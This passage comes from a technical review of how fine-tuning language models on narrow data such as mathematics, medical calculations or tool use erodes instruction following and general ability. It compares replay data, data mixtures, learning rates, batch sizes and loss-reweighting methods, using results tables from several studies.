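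When fine-tuning included no general data, the average IFEval score fell by 44.9 points, and the median answer to an IFEval prompt shrank from 190 words to 20. When a prompt asked for an all-lowercase letter urging a friend to vote, the original SmolLM3 wrote 155 words, while the fine-tuned version wrote one sentence that started with a capital letter. Multiple-choice knowledge scores barely changed, because that test compared the probabilities the model assigned to the answer options and didn't require it to write anything.

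The remedy was to add one general example for every factual one. The general prompts covered instruction following, academic questions, mathematics, code and translation. Shi and colleagues compared several sources for the added text. In one version, the model learned to reproduce its own earlier answers word for word. In the full InstructReplay method, it learned to match the original model's probabilities for every possible next token. The quantity that training minimised was:

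loss = loss on the new facts + 0.25 × KL divergence from the original model on the replayed answers

KL divergence measures how much two models' next-token probabilities differ, so this second term is zero as long as the model's probabilities on those answers stay the same.

| Added to the factual data | IFEval change | Average forgetting, five tests | Gain on new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −44.9 | 28.1 | 15.2 |
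| Text the model generated without a prompt, matched by probabilities | −14.2 | 9.2 | 15.6 |
| General prompts with the dataset's own answers | −7.4 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| General prompts with the model's earlier answers | −4.0 | 3.1 | 15.0 |
| The same answers, matched by probabilities | −2.6 | 2.4 | 15.5 |

Adding ordinary instruction data removed almost three quarters of the forgetting without reducing how many new facts the model learned. Replacing the dataset's answers with the model's own removed more than half of the remaining forgetting. The dataset's answers came from another source, so learning them moved the model away from its original behaviour in a different direction. Training on them lowered SmolLM3's multiple-choice knowledge score by 18.2 points in one domain and 12.3 in the other. This may also help explain why general data gave mixed results for chat models in CapTrack.

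*Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) reports a similar result for models that handle images as well as text. Training on answers that a model had generated itself prevented much more forgetting than training on a mix of answers with and without written reasoning, even though the self-generated answers all had the same format. Variety of style seems to matter less than closeness to what the model would have written.

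These findings probably apply only partly to mathematics. The models learned to be terse from factual answers that averaged about 30 tokens, whereas training on long reasoning traces teaches models to write at length. The five tests also resemble the replayed prompts, and none is a conversation. Shi and colleagues say they don't know whether replay protects abilities missing from the replayed data, such as safe behaviour.

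### General conversations and conversations about mathematics

In *MathChat*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained two 7B chat models, Mistral-Instruct and Gemma-it, on about 540,000 mathematics examples. They then measured the effect of adding 53,000 general instructions, followed by 50,000 general conversations from UltraChat. In a separate version, they combined the mathematics examples with 147,478 synthetic dialogues about mathematics problems.

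The tests extend GSM8K into multi-turn conversations. In one, the model answers a problem and then two follow-up questions, with its earlier answers left in the conversation. In two others, it must find the mistake in a wrong solution or write a new problem similar to a given one. GPT-4 scores the responses in these two tests from 1 to 5.

| Training (Mistral / Gemma) | First question, % correct | Third question, % correct | Finding a mistake: follows instructions | Writing a problem: follows instructions |
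|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (chat parent) | 32.1 / 37.6 | 13.7 / 10.6 | 3.50 / 3.07 | 4.44 / 3.09 |
| Mathematics | 70.2 / 70.7 | 24.6 / 19.9 | 2.18 / 1.69 | 3.54 / 3.24 |
| Plus general instructions | 70.7 / 72.0 | 27.7 / 32.6 | 2.34 / 1.76 | 4.08 / 3.34 |
| Plus general conversations | 71.8 / 74.7 | 27.4 / 33.6 | 2.31 / 2.05 | 4.39 / 3.64 |
| Mathematics and mathematical dialogues | 71.0 / 72.1 | 28.0 / 32.6 | 3.40 / 3.43 | 4.70 / 3.77 |

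General data didn't reduce accuracy on the original problems, and it improved the answers to follow-up questions. It also restored most of Mistral's lost ability to write problems, but it barely helped either model find mistakes. Given a wrong solution to analyse, these models typically produced only a statement that it was correct. Only the mathematical dialogues restored the ability to find mistakes to about the parent model's level or above.

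Even 50,000 general conversations may not restore every conversational skill. An assistant might still tell a student that a wrong answer is right, a serious problem that MT-Bench might not reveal. However, the mathematical dialogues may have had an advantage, because GPT-4 wrote some of them, produced the mathematical benchmark's reference answers and marked the results. That benchmark also covers only conversations about mathematics, so a model could do well on it and still be poor at discussing anything else.

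Liang and colleagues argue that specialised models are particularly bad at building on earlier turns. A model that solves a share x of first questions should solve x² of the second questions if it has the same chance on the second, but only after getting the first right. By this rule, the mathematics-trained Mistral should have solved 49% of the second questions but solved only 32%, while its chat parent should have solved 10% but solved 20%. GPT-4o, a general model, also fell short, solving 78% rather than the predicted 92%. The follow-up questions are harder, which makes any model with a high first score look bad, so the comparison is weak evidence about specialisation.

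A test of tutoring found a similar result with more open-ended answers. *Language Models as Science Tutors* (Chevalier, Geng and colleagues, 2024) used 834 questions that students might ask about textbook chapters. Seventeen researchers with teaching experience wrote the questions and listed the points a good answer should cover, and GPT-4 marked answers against those lists. The team took Llemma-7B, a base model already trained on a lot of mathematical text, extended the length of text it could handle, and then fine-tuned it.

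| Fine-tuning data | Tutoring score, chapter provided | Tutoring score, no chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems (MetaMath) | 14.5 | 20.5 |
| General conversations (UltraChat) | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| General conversations and MetaMath | 35.0 | 45.1 |
| Science tutoring dialogues | 47.8 | 48.2 |
| Science tutoring dialogues and MetaMath | 50.5 | 46.6 |

The model trained only on mathematics problems was a very poor tutor, even though many of the questions were about mathematics. In the mixed data, mathematics replaced half of the general conversations, so the small drop in one column may come from having fewer conversations. Chevalier and colleagues also found that adding MetaMath to the science dialogues improved problem solving substantially, while adding it to dialogues about all subjects, including the humanities, barely helped. The choice of dialogues therefore affected mathematics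 as well as conversation.

### Mixtures in open model reports

Few developers publish what happens when they leave out one kind of data, but a team at the Chinese telecoms company ZTE did so in *NebulaExp-8B* (2026). The team trained Qwen3-8B-Base separately on 100,000 mathematics examples, 100,000 coding examples and 150,000 other examples. They also trained it on a mixture drawn from all three sets, with 44,000 mathematics, 17,000 coding and 89,000 other examples. The training answers in these first experiments contained no long reasoning traces.

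| Model | AIME 2024 | IFEval | LiveBench, mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Qwen's own chat model, thinking off | 29.2 | 82.6 | 53.1 |
| Mathematics only | 42.5 | 76.5 | 43.7 |
| Code only | 33.3 | 79.1 | 44.2 |
| Other data only | 31.7 | 75.8 | 43.9 |
| Mixture | 44.2 | 77.1 | 46.5 |

The mixture did about as well at mathematics as mathematics alone (slightly better on AIME 2024, slightly worse on AIME 2025 and MATH-500), but hardly improved instruction following. The "other" data covered many subjects, but the team had selected them for long reasoning, and they produced the lowest IFEval score. Covering many subjects was clearly not enough, and the training data had to include instruction following itself. When the team added examples made to teach it, IFEval rose to 82.3. Reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and instruction following also raised IFEval, from 77.1 to 81.0,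 without lowering the AIME 2024 score.

Data quality mattered as well. In one run with 100,000 examples, removing the roughly 7% whose answers failed a correctness check raised the score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, from 81.2 to 83.4, and the score on AIME 2025, a math test, from 22.1 to 29.2. Instruction following improved more from this than from mixing domains.

Qwen3-8B is another developer's chat model built from the same base, so the gaps between it and the other models in the table don't measure forgetting. Still, Qwen3-8B scored 45.9 on LiveBench's language tasks and the mathematics-only model scored 17.2, which suggests that mathematics-only training leaves a weakness that IFEval doesn't detect.

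The team also trained the same base model only on long mathematical traces. Its IFEval scores then ranged from 22.9 to 32.4, depending on the traces, compared with 76.5 after training on mathematics without traces. Some of that gap may come from how the evaluation treats reasoning text, as with Qwen3-14B. Even so, changing the form of the mathematics answers affected the score far more than mixing in other subjects.

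In *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on another open model, the developers used supervised fine-tuning on general data and examples of multi-step tool use to establish how the model responds, and left most of the improvement in mathematics and code to reinforcement learning. They chose the data mixture by testing candidate runs. This approach avoids a stage of mathematics-only fine-tuning, but it isn't a controlled test of whether including one would have been worse.

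### Choosing the proportions

General data can improve the specialised skill itself. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), the researchers moved some generic web text from an earlier training stage into the stage that taught the target domain, keeping the total number of steps the same. With the best proportion of web text, the loss on mathematical text fell as much as it would have with 1.49 times as much mathematics data. The equivalent figure was 1.87 times for instruction data and 1.09 times for code. Loss measures how well a model predicts mathematical text, not how well it solves problems, but the result makes it less likely that general data are wasted on a mathematics model.

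Li, Liu and Xing (2025), in *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, similarly found that tripling the instruction data for Llama-3.2-3B made it better at predicting mathematics and code. They tried to calculate the best mixture from a formula for the loss in each domain:

loss = C × (N + k × M^α)^(−β) + E

N is the amount of data from the domain, and M is the amount from all other domains. The term k × M^α estimates how much in-domain data would have the same effect as the other data, and E is the loss that no amount of data would remove. Once the constants are known, a computer can search for the proportions that minimise the total loss over all domains.

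The best proportions changed with the total amount of data, so a mixture that works for a small run may not suit a large one. On average, the calculated mixtures came within 0.66% of the lowest loss that Li and colleagues found in each domain by trying many combinations. The constants are less reliable, because the method fits five of them to only five measurements per domain. Harada and colleagues found that some kinds of training data helped with particular tasks in every base model they tried, but other effects varied a lot between models.

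Zhang (2026), in *DomainPilot*, adjusted the data mixture for the base version of Qwen3-1.7B according to how fast the loss fell in each domain. The original mixture had eight kinds of data, including chat, mathematics, science and software engineering. Chat appeared to converge fastest, so Zhang reduced its share by 8%. Zhang did not change the share of mathematics, but increased software engineering by 15% and computer terminal tasks by 25%.

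The score on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, rose from 69.8 to 71.8, and the AIME 2024 score rose from 41.1 to 42.9. Programming and tool use scores each rose by almost four points. So some chat data could be removed from the original mixture without harming general knowledge. But the cut was small. If the 8% is relative to the old share, as the method's formula implies, a chat share of 20% would have fallen only to 18.4%.

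Zhang didn't test conversation, so the experiment can't show whether the assistant became worse to talk to. The reason for cutting chat data is also weak, since the fitted curve explained only 18% of the variation in chat loss. Chat loss may stop falling early just because an ordinary message has many acceptable replies and the model can't predict which one the training data will contain.

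## How learning rate, batch size and training length change the trade-off

Training settings can cause much of the loss of general ability that seems to come from narrow data. In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), Zhu, Xie and colleagues trained the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 45,000 long mathematical reasoning traces, for up to ten passes, at learning rates of 2e-5 and 5e-6. The learning rate scales how far each update moves the model's weights.

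| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.25 | 73.94 |
| SFT at 2e-5 | 22.08 | 54.42 |
| SFT at 5e-6 | 21.25 | 68.87 |
| Proximal SFT at 1e-6 | 19.38 | 73.03 |
| Proximal SFT at 3e-6 | 22.50 | 71.32 |

With ordinary SFT, the lower learning rate lowered the AIME score by 0.83 points, or a quarter of one problem out of 30. It also reduced the drop on IFEval from 19.5 points to 5.1. The model and data were the same in both runs, so about three quarters of the IFEval drop came from the higher learning rate.

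Truncation may explain some of that difference, because Zhu and colleagues limited IFEval responses to 4,096 tokens. They also tried the lower rate only on Qwen, so nobody knows how much of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's 44.7-point IFEval loss at 2e-5 it would have prevented.

The paper's main subject is proximal SFT, which limits how fast any token's probability can rise. The method compares the model with a copy saved a few updates earlier and stops raising a token's probability once it is more than 28% higher than in the copy. For example, a token with a probability of 0.10 in the copy can rise to about 0.128 until a newer copy replaces the old one.

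With a learning rate of 3e-6, proximal SFT beat ordinary SFT by 17 points on IFEval when ordinary SFT used 2e-5, but by only 2.5 points when it used 5e-6. Lowering ordinary SFT's learning rate therefore closed most of the gap. For Llama, proximal SFT was compared only with ordinary SFT at 2e-5, so its 36-point advantage on IFEval could be inflated in the same way.

### Medical calculations and shopping searches

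Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, found a similar pattern outside mathematics. Their main dataset, MedCalc, has 10,100 training examples, each with a short patient note, a question such as what the patient's stroke-risk score is, and a worked answer. They measured general ability by averaging scores on IFEval, GSM8K (school mathematics) and HumanEval (programming), leaving out any test on which a model was weak to begin with.

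| Model | MedCalc, 1e-6 | MedCalc, 5e-6 | General, 1e-6 | General, 5e-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.5 | 54.6 | 62.0 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8 | 57.8 | 78.4 | 54.3 |
| Gemma3-4B | 55.9 | 55.1 | 67.3 | 26.6 |
| Average | 53.4 | 55.8 | 69.2 | 38.1 |

Raising the learning rate from 1e-6 to 5e-6 improved the MedCalc score by 2.4 points but lowered general ability by 31 points. Lin and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best MedCalc score in each run, as a developer who cared only about the medical task would. Such a developer would prefer the higher rate for both Qwen models and might never notice the loss in general ability.

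The harmful learning rate here, 5e-6, is the same one that preserved instruction following in the mathematics experiment. One likely reason for the different outcomes is the number of updates. Lin and colleagues trained for 20 passes in batches of 16, or about 12,600 updates, while ten passes over the mathematics traces in batches of 256 took fewer than 1,800. The models and data also differ, but no single learning rate is safe for every run.

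Their second dataset, ESCI, contains pairs of shopping searches and products. The model must label each product as an exact match, a substitute, a complement or irrelevant. They trained some models to write out reasoning before the label and others to give only the label. The lowest learning rate, 1e-6, gave the best trade-off for models trained with reasoning, but 5e-6 did about as well for models trained to give only the label.

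They also trained DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a coding model, on MetaMathQA, which has 395,000 mathematics examples. A learning rate of 5e-6 gave the best balance between mathematics and general ability. Lowering it to 5e-7 limited how well the model learned mathematics, so a lower rate is useful only if the model still learns the task.

### Why smaller steps might forget less

Lin and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. A model that predicts a text well can compress it into a short code, because a token with probability p needs −log p units of code. They treat forgetting as an increase in the code length of general text, which the model already predicts well, and learning as a decrease in the code length of the new domain's text. Their first theorem gives an upper limit on forgetting:

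increase on general text ≤ k₁ × G + k₂ × G² × λ

G is the improvement on the new domain, λ is the effective size of each step, and k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the model and the data. If G is 2, k₁ is 0.1 and k₂ is 0.3, the limit on forgetting is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 with steps of size 0.5, and 0.2 + 0.12 = 0.32 with steps of size 0.1. Only the second term shrinks with the step size, so even tiny steps don't guarantee zero forgetting.

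The theorem compares runs that reach the same improvement G, and a run with smaller steps needs more of them to reach it. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that lowering the learning rate while keeping the number of updates fixed will produce a better model.

The second theorem concerns hard tokens, which are tokens the model gives a low probability. For a fixed amount of tolerated forgetting, the largest safe step is proportional to 1/√s, where s is the average number of hard tokens in a training answer. If a reasoned answer has 25 hard tokens and a bare label has one, training on labels can use steps five times as large, which fits the ESCI results.

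This account of the results is plausible, but it has not been proven for real training runs. The theorems bound worst-case forgetting, and a model could forget far less. They also apply to a simplified version of SFT, in which each step moves the model's probabilities a fraction of the way towards those of the training data. Finally, they concern how well a model predicts text, which is only loosely related to how well it answers users.

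### Holding back the hardest tokens

If hard tokens do most of the damage, reducing their influence should help. Lin and colleagues call their method for this token-adaptive loss reweighting, or TALR. It multiplies each token's loss by a weight:

w = p^(1/τ)

Here p is the probability the model currently gives the token, and τ controls how sharply the weight falls for hard tokens. The formula comes from choosing weights that favour tokens with low losses, with a penalty for concentrating all the weight on a few tokens.

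With τ = 0.5, a token with a probability of 0.9 has a weight of 0.81, and its loss falls from 0.105 to 0.085. A token with a probability of 0.1 has a weight of 0.01, and its loss falls from 2.30 to 0.023. The low-probability token therefore contributes about a quarter as much to the loss as the high-probability one under TALR, compared with about 22 times as much in ordinary SFT.

The model can still learn hard tokens, because their weights never fall below 0.01 and grow as their probabilities rise. The method also recalculates τ for every batch from the typical loss in that batch. With τ fixed at 1, Qwen3-4B never got above 21.7% on MedCalc, compared with 58.3% when τ was recalculated.

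At a learning rate of 5e-6, TALR raised the average general score from 38.1 to 50.2 compared with ordinary SFT, but lowered the MedCalc score from 55.8 to 54.2. At 1e-6, it raised the general score from 69.2 to 71.7 and lowered the MedCalc score from 53.4 to 50.1. Ordinary SFT at the lower rate therefore scored 19 points higher on general ability than TALR at the higher rate, and less than a point lower on MedCalc. TALR is mainly useful when a developer needs the higher rate for some other reason.

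A KL penalty for drifting from the parent model did little in either study. Lin and colleagues gave it a weight of only 0.001, but Zhu and colleagues used 0.5 and still scored only 55.4 on IFEval, compared with 54.4 without it. Shi and colleagues had good results with a KL term, but they applied it to answers to general prompts, where there was general behaviour to protect.

Hard tokens may be a particular problem with long reasoning traces. In the proximal SFT runs, the tokens that most often hit the limit included "wait" and "alternatively", which mark a change of direction in the reasoning. An ordinary chat model rarely uses these words in a mathematics solution, but they're part of the habit that the training is supposed to teach.

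### Choosing settings by gain and retention

Joshi and colleagues make the broadest case that training settings explain much of the forgetting attributed to SFT. They reran experiments that others had used to argue that SFT causes forgetting because its training answers are off-policy, and changed only the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples per update).

In one of these experiments, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned to choose software tools and fill in their inputs. The table shows results for two SFT settings, averaged over three runs.

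| Setting | Tool use | Average of six older abilities | IFEval | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.24 | 64.97 | 73.26 | 64.02 |
| 5e-5, batches of 64 | 67.35 | 54.26 | 40.05 | 47.36 |
| 1e-5, batches of 16 | 66.32 | 63.54 | 69.86 | 61.18 |

The gentler setting scored 1.03 percentage points lower on tool use, a difference of one question on the 97-question test, and kept about 9.27 points more of the older abilities. On IFEval, it lost 3 points instead of 33.

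A developer who looked only at tool use would choose the first setting. Joshi and colleagues propose two rules that take retention into account:

1. Add the gain on the new task to the change in the average score on older abilities, and choose the setting with the highest total.
2. Decide how much forgetting is acceptable, discard every setting that exceeds it, and choose the largest gain among the rest.

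For the aggressive setting, the gain is 67.35 − 41.24 = 26.11 and the change in older abilities is 54.26 − 64.97 = −10.71, for a total of 15.40. For the gentler setting, the gain is 25.08 and the change is −1.43, for a total of 23.65. The gentler setting is therefore better under the first rule. It is also better under the second rule if the forgetting budget is 2 points. With a budget of 12 points, both settings qualify and the aggressive one is better by a single question.

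Under the first rule, one point on the new task counts as much as one point on the average of all the older abilities, but a developer of a chat assistant might reasonably give a lost point of instruction following several times as much weight.

The reruns with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave even larger differences. Training on multiple-choice knowledge questions at a learning rate of 5e-5 in batches of 128 raised the score on those questions by 9.3 points and lowered the score on other abilities by 33.0. At 1e-5 in batches of 16, the scores rose by 12.1 and 0.6 points respectively. The second setting was better on both measures, so there was no trade-off between them in these reruns.

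Training the same model to follow instructions did produce a trade-off. The aggressive setting gained 22.6 points on IFEval but lost 25.9 elsewhere, while the gentler one gained 18.2 and lost 1.6. Reinforcement learning did best, gaining 21.4 and losing 2.0.

### What the average hides

In their main experiments, Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on chemistry questions, tool use or questions from the US bar exam. For each task they tried seven learning rates and three batch sizes, and used nine kinds of test to measure how well the model kept its earlier abilities. They compared SFT with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), in which the model learns from its own answers with guidance from a copy of itself that has seen the reference answer.

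The next table shows the settings that the first rule selected. All figures are changes in percentage points from the parent model.

| Task and method | New task | Average of nine older abilities | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, SFT | +34.6 | −1.4 | −9.0 |
| Chemistry, SDFT | +37.0 | −3.2 | −15.6 |
| Tool use, SFT | +28.5 | −2.8 | −7.4 |
| Tool use, SDFT | +28.5 | −2.1 | −12.7 |
| Law, SFT | +23.3 | −9.9 | −22.9 |
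| Law, SDFT | +26.7 | −5.4 | −23.3 |

By average score, well-tuned SFT is about as good as SDFT on chemistry and tool use, and worse on law. SDFT works across a wider range of learning rates, but it still needs tuning and takes about 1.9 times as much computation to train.

Even the recommended settings lowered IFEval by 7 to 23 points (last column), and SDFT lowered it more than SFT did on every task. After chemistry training, SFT's average fell by only 1.4 points, partly because the coding score rose by almost six. Many users would find an assistant worse if it improved at coding but lost nine points in instruction following, even though its average would barely change.

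Hyperparameter tuning didn't solve the problem for law either. When forgetting was limited to 3 points, SFT gained at most 7.3 points on the bar exam questions, compared with 18.5 for SDFT. At the setting with the best total, SFT lowered the score on MATH, a mathematics test, from 72.3 to 52.9, while SDFT lowered it by about two points. No combination of learning rate and batch size removed this loss, so the training data or the method must account for some of it.

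Forgetting was greatest on tests where the model has to write its answer. At the highest learning rate, scores on instruction following, coding, mathematics and safety fell by an average of 20 to 49 points, depending on the task and the method, while scores on multiple-choice tests fell by 3 to 8 points. Lin and colleagues also found that higher rates did less harm on multiple-choice questions than on tests that require writing. A developer who checks only a multiple-choice benchmark could therefore choose a learning rate that is much too high.

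None of these results are direct evidence about mathematics training or conversation. The training answers for chemistry, tool use and law were much shorter than long reasoning traces, and the retention tests included no open-ended dialogue. In the tool-use comparison above, Joshi and colleagues also tested the models without the usual chat formatting.

A low learning rate may not protect conversational style as well as it protects test scores. Thede and colleagues used a low learning rate and a single pass over their legal data, yet the Llama and Gemma models' answers still became more than a third shorter.

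### Batch size, a third pass and early warnings

With a fixed number of passes over the training data, smaller batches mean more updates. Joshi and colleagues found that batches of 16 generally matched or exceeded the gains from larger batches without more forgetting, as long as the learning rate was below the level where severe forgetting began.

The proximal SFT experiments suggest that a smaller batch can improve mathematics but weaken instruction following. When Zhu and colleagues halved the batch size from 32 to 16 and kept the learning rate at 1e-6, the AIME 2024 score rose from 19.4 to 21.6, but the IFEval score fell from 73.0 to 69.3.

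In the chemistry experiment, training longer at a low learning rate did not fully match the results of a higher rate. A third pass brought a small gain with little change in retention, but the result still trailed the best two-pass runs at higher rates. Three passes may be too few, since Gemma3-4B in the MedCalc experiments reached its best score at 1e-6 only after about 12 passes.

Stopping early is not a reliable remedy either, because severe forgetting began early in training. Joshi and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that wouldn't require testing older abilities, but neither the training loss nor the distance the weights had moved distinguished the runs that forgot a lot from those that didn't.

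Two shortcuts reduced the work of finding good settings. For all three tasks, measuring three of the nine abilities (general knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful requests) led to the same choice of settings as measuring all nine. A simple search procedure needed four runs per task instead of 21 and found the best SFT setting for chemistry and tool use. For law, its choice had a total score 2.7 points below the best. But both shortcuts reproduce a choice based on the average, so they can also miss losses in instruction following and conversation.

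### When a lower learning rate made things worse

Ren and colleagues got the opposite result when they fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on long mathematical traces.

| Training | AIME 2024 | IFEval | AlpacaEval reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 64.2 | 0.53 |
| 5e-5, one pass | 44.3 | 54.3 | 0.42 |
| 1e-5, one pass | 28.7 | 40.5 | −0.84 |
| 1e-5, two passes | 39.0 | 41.6 | −0.89 |

At the lower learning rate, the model learned less mathematics and lost more of its ability to follow instructions. A second pass over the training data made up much of the shortfall in mathematics but hardly changed the model's IFEval score.

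Long traces can't be the whole explanation, because the chat model in the proximal SFT paper was also trained on long mathematical traces, and the lower learning rate still helped. The starting model is a more plausible reason. A chat model already has behaviours, such as ending its answers, that small updates can leave intact, while a base model has to learn them. But an early decline isn't unique to base models. Ren and colleagues cite an earlier study, *Through the Valley*, in which chat models trained on a limited number of long traces also wrote longer answers and got worse at mathematics, then recovered with more data.

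The best explanation seems to be that the low-rate runs stopped too soon. When Ren and colleagues trained at a learning rate of 5e-5 for eight passes, IFEval scores fell sharply and then recovered, so a run at a lower rate could easily end while scores are still near their lowest.

A rough calculation supports this. The runs used AdamW, which moves a weight at each update by an amount roughly proportional to the learning rate. The sum of the learning rates over all updates is therefore a crude measure of how much training a model has had. The rate climbs from near zero during the first tenth of a run and then declines. In the eight-pass run, the climb lasted 64 updates, so the early checkpoints had received very little training.

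| Run | Sum of learning rates (× 10⁻⁴) | AIME 2024 | IFEval | AlpacaEval reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-pass run, after 20 updates | 1.6 | 24.3 | 35.6 | −1.94 |
| 1e-5, one pass | 4.1 | 28.7 | 40.5 | −0.84 |
| Eight-pass run, after 40 updates | 6.4 | 39.1 | 45.4 | −0.30 |
| 1e-5, two passes | 8.1 | 39.0 | 41.6 | −0.89 |
| 5e-5, one pass | 20 | 44.3 | 54.3 | 0.42 |
| Eight-pass run, after 80 updates | 24 | 48.3 | 58.2 | 0.53 |

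Ordered this way, the runs seem to follow a single path. The one-pass run at 1e-5 falls between the 20th and 40th updates of the long run on all three tests. The two-pass run at 1e-5 matches the 40-update checkpoint almost exactly in mathematics but departs slightly from this pattern on IFEval and AlpacaEval, so the sum doesn't capture everything.

The size of each step matters too. In the tool-use experiment, the gentle setting made about 506 updates at a learning rate of up to 1e-5, and the aggressive setting made about 126 at up to 5e-5. The learning rates summed over all updates were similar, but the gentle setting scored 9 points higher on retention. For a chat model learning from short answers, many small steps were clearly better than a few large ones.

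These results are compatible with the theory that smaller steps reduce forgetting, because the theory is about runs with equal gains. The two learning rates in the proximal SFT paper produced nearly equal gains on AIME, but in the experiment by Ren and colleagues, the lower rate had produced less than half the gain of the higher one after one pass.

To settle the question, researchers could train the same base model at 1e-5 for about 40 passes, enough to match the eight-pass run's summed learning rate. Repeating this with a chat model would show whether the starting model also matters.

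This also complicates the claim that high learning rates explain the large losses in earlier studies. Huan and colleagues used the same learning rate, 5e-5, for only about 140 updates. So lowering the rate without adding updates would probably have made their model even worse at following instructions.

### Repeated examples and overly aggressive training

More training can mean more passes over the same examples or a single pass over more examples. Ren and colleagues compared the two with Qwen3-14B-Base, keeping the learning rate at 5e-5. The first row below shows the earlier one-pass run, and the other rows show runs of 640 updates each.

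| Examples | Passes | Batch size | Updates | AIME 2024 | IFEval | AlpacaEval reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1 | 256 | 80 | 44.3 | 54.3 | 0.42 |
| 20,000 | 1 | 32 | 640 | 48.0 | 59.8 | 0.93 |
| 2,500 | 8 | 32 | 640 | 61.7 | 63.4 | 1.10 |
| 20,000 | 8 | 256 | 640 | 66.0 | 68.9 | 1.42 |

The model learned much more mathematics from eight passes over 2,500 traces than from one pass over 20,000, with the same batch size and number of updates. It also scored 3.6 points higher on IFEval, but that was not much more than the variation between repeated runs of the main experiment. Still, training repeatedly on fewer problems did not make general answers worse.

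The first two rows show the effect of batch size. The model saw the same 20,000 traces once in both runs, but smaller batches gave it eight times as many updates and better scores on all three tests. This agrees with the idea that the one-pass run ended too soon.

Ren and colleagues attribute the last row's advantage over the third to its greater variety of examples. That's probably part of the reason, but the last row also used batches eight times as large, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety.

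To find out when training becomes excessive, they tried four schedules on the full set of traces:

| Learning rate | Passes | Rate declines after warm-up? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5e-5 | 8 | Yes | Recovery after the early dip |
| 5e-5 | 16 | Yes | Stable or still improving on most tests |
| 5e-5 | 16 | No | Late decline on some tests outside mathematics |
| 1e-4 | 16 | No | Broad decline, including in mathematics |

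Doubling the number of passes over the data did little harm by itself. Clear overfitting appeared only when training combined a high, constant learning rate with many passes. Several tests showed the early dip even with a constant learning rate, so the usual decline in the rate doesn't cause the recovery.

Under the most aggressive schedule, responses also started to get longer again as scores fell. Because responses were unusually long during both the early dip and the late decline, developers who train on long traces could use response length on a few dozen ordinary requests as a quick warning sign. This check wouldn't detect every problem, because a model can give short answers that ignore what the user asked for.

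## Why training on one domain changes answers in others

Fine-tuning on mathematics can change a model's advice about a flatmate who hasn't paid the rent, because the model uses the same weights for both and the loss covers only the mathematics.

How hard a training answer pushes on the weights depends on how improbable the model finds its tokens. The model first computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and then converts the logits into probabilities. If the target token has probability p, training pushes the logits as follows:

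push on the target token = 1 − p, upwards

push on any other token = that token's own probability, downwards

A target token with a probability of 1% gets a push of 0.99 on its logit, about ten times the push of 0.10 that a target token with a probability of 90% gets.

Part of that push carries over to other prompts. In the last layer, a token's logit is the product of that token's weights and the hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the text so far. One simple training step on a mathematics problem changes the same token's logit on any other prompt by:

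change in logit = learning rate × (1 − p) × (hidden state on the problem · hidden state on the other prompt)

Suppose the hidden state is (1, 2) on the problem and (2, 0) on the question about rent, and the learning rate is 0.1. If the target token is "Wait" and has a probability of 1% on the problem, the step raises its logit by 0.1 × 0.99 × 5 = 0.50 on the problem and by 0.1 × 0.99 × 2 = 0.20 on the rent question. If "Wait" also had a probability of 1% on the rent question, it now has about 1.2%, and such changes add up over many steps. The logit on the rent question would stay the same only if the dot product of the two hidden states were zero, which is unlikely when both prompts are in English and come just before an assistant's answer.

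Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, and training changes the earlier layers too, but the example still shows why some spillover is normal. It doesn't explain why one training run ruins a model's conversation while another with similar gains hardly affects it. Researchers have proposed at least three explanations. The damaged model may have changed more from the original model, its training may have contradicted predictions to which it had assigned high probability, or it may still have the old ability but treat the prompt as the wrong kind of task.

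### Distance from the parent model

Huan and colleagues used the KL divergence between next-token probabilities to measure how far their mathematics-only models had moved from Qwen3-14B-Base. On mathematics problems, the divergence was 0.372 for the model trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with thinking off and 0.084 for the model trained by reinforcement learning (RL). On IFEval prompts, which are not mathematical, it was 0.283 for the SFT model and 0.019 for the RL model. The SFT model's shift on these prompts was about three quarters as large as on mathematics, while the RL model's was less than a quarter as large.

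Huan and colleagues also had each model write answers and checked how highly the base model would have ranked each token. The average difference in rank was 10.6 places for the same SFT model and 0.98 for the RL model. With thinking on, the SFT model never finished the resignation email, and the shifted tokens in its response included "Hmm", "Wait" and "Alternatively", which are typical of mathematical reasoning. That response had 158 shifted tokens and the RL model's had 14, but the SFT response was more than ten times as long, so the counts don't show that a larger share of its tokens had shifted.

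For a third measurement, Huan and colleagues recorded the models' hidden states at every layer, reduced them to two dimensions, and calculated how far their average position had moved from the base model's. The table shows this shift alongside the models' scores on the four non-reasoning tests (CoQA, MC-TACO, IFEval and HaluEval).

| Model | Mean hidden-state shift, non-reasoning tests | Average score, non-reasoning tests | IFEval |
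|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | – | 45.7 | 69.2 |
| RL on mathematics | 36.9 | 53.2 | 70.0 |
| SFT on mathematics, thinking on | 38.2 | 21.1 | 42.3 |
| SFT on mathematics, thinking off | 113.7 | 29.0 | 41.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, Qwen's own chat model, thinking off | 129.8 | 70.1 | 90.5 |

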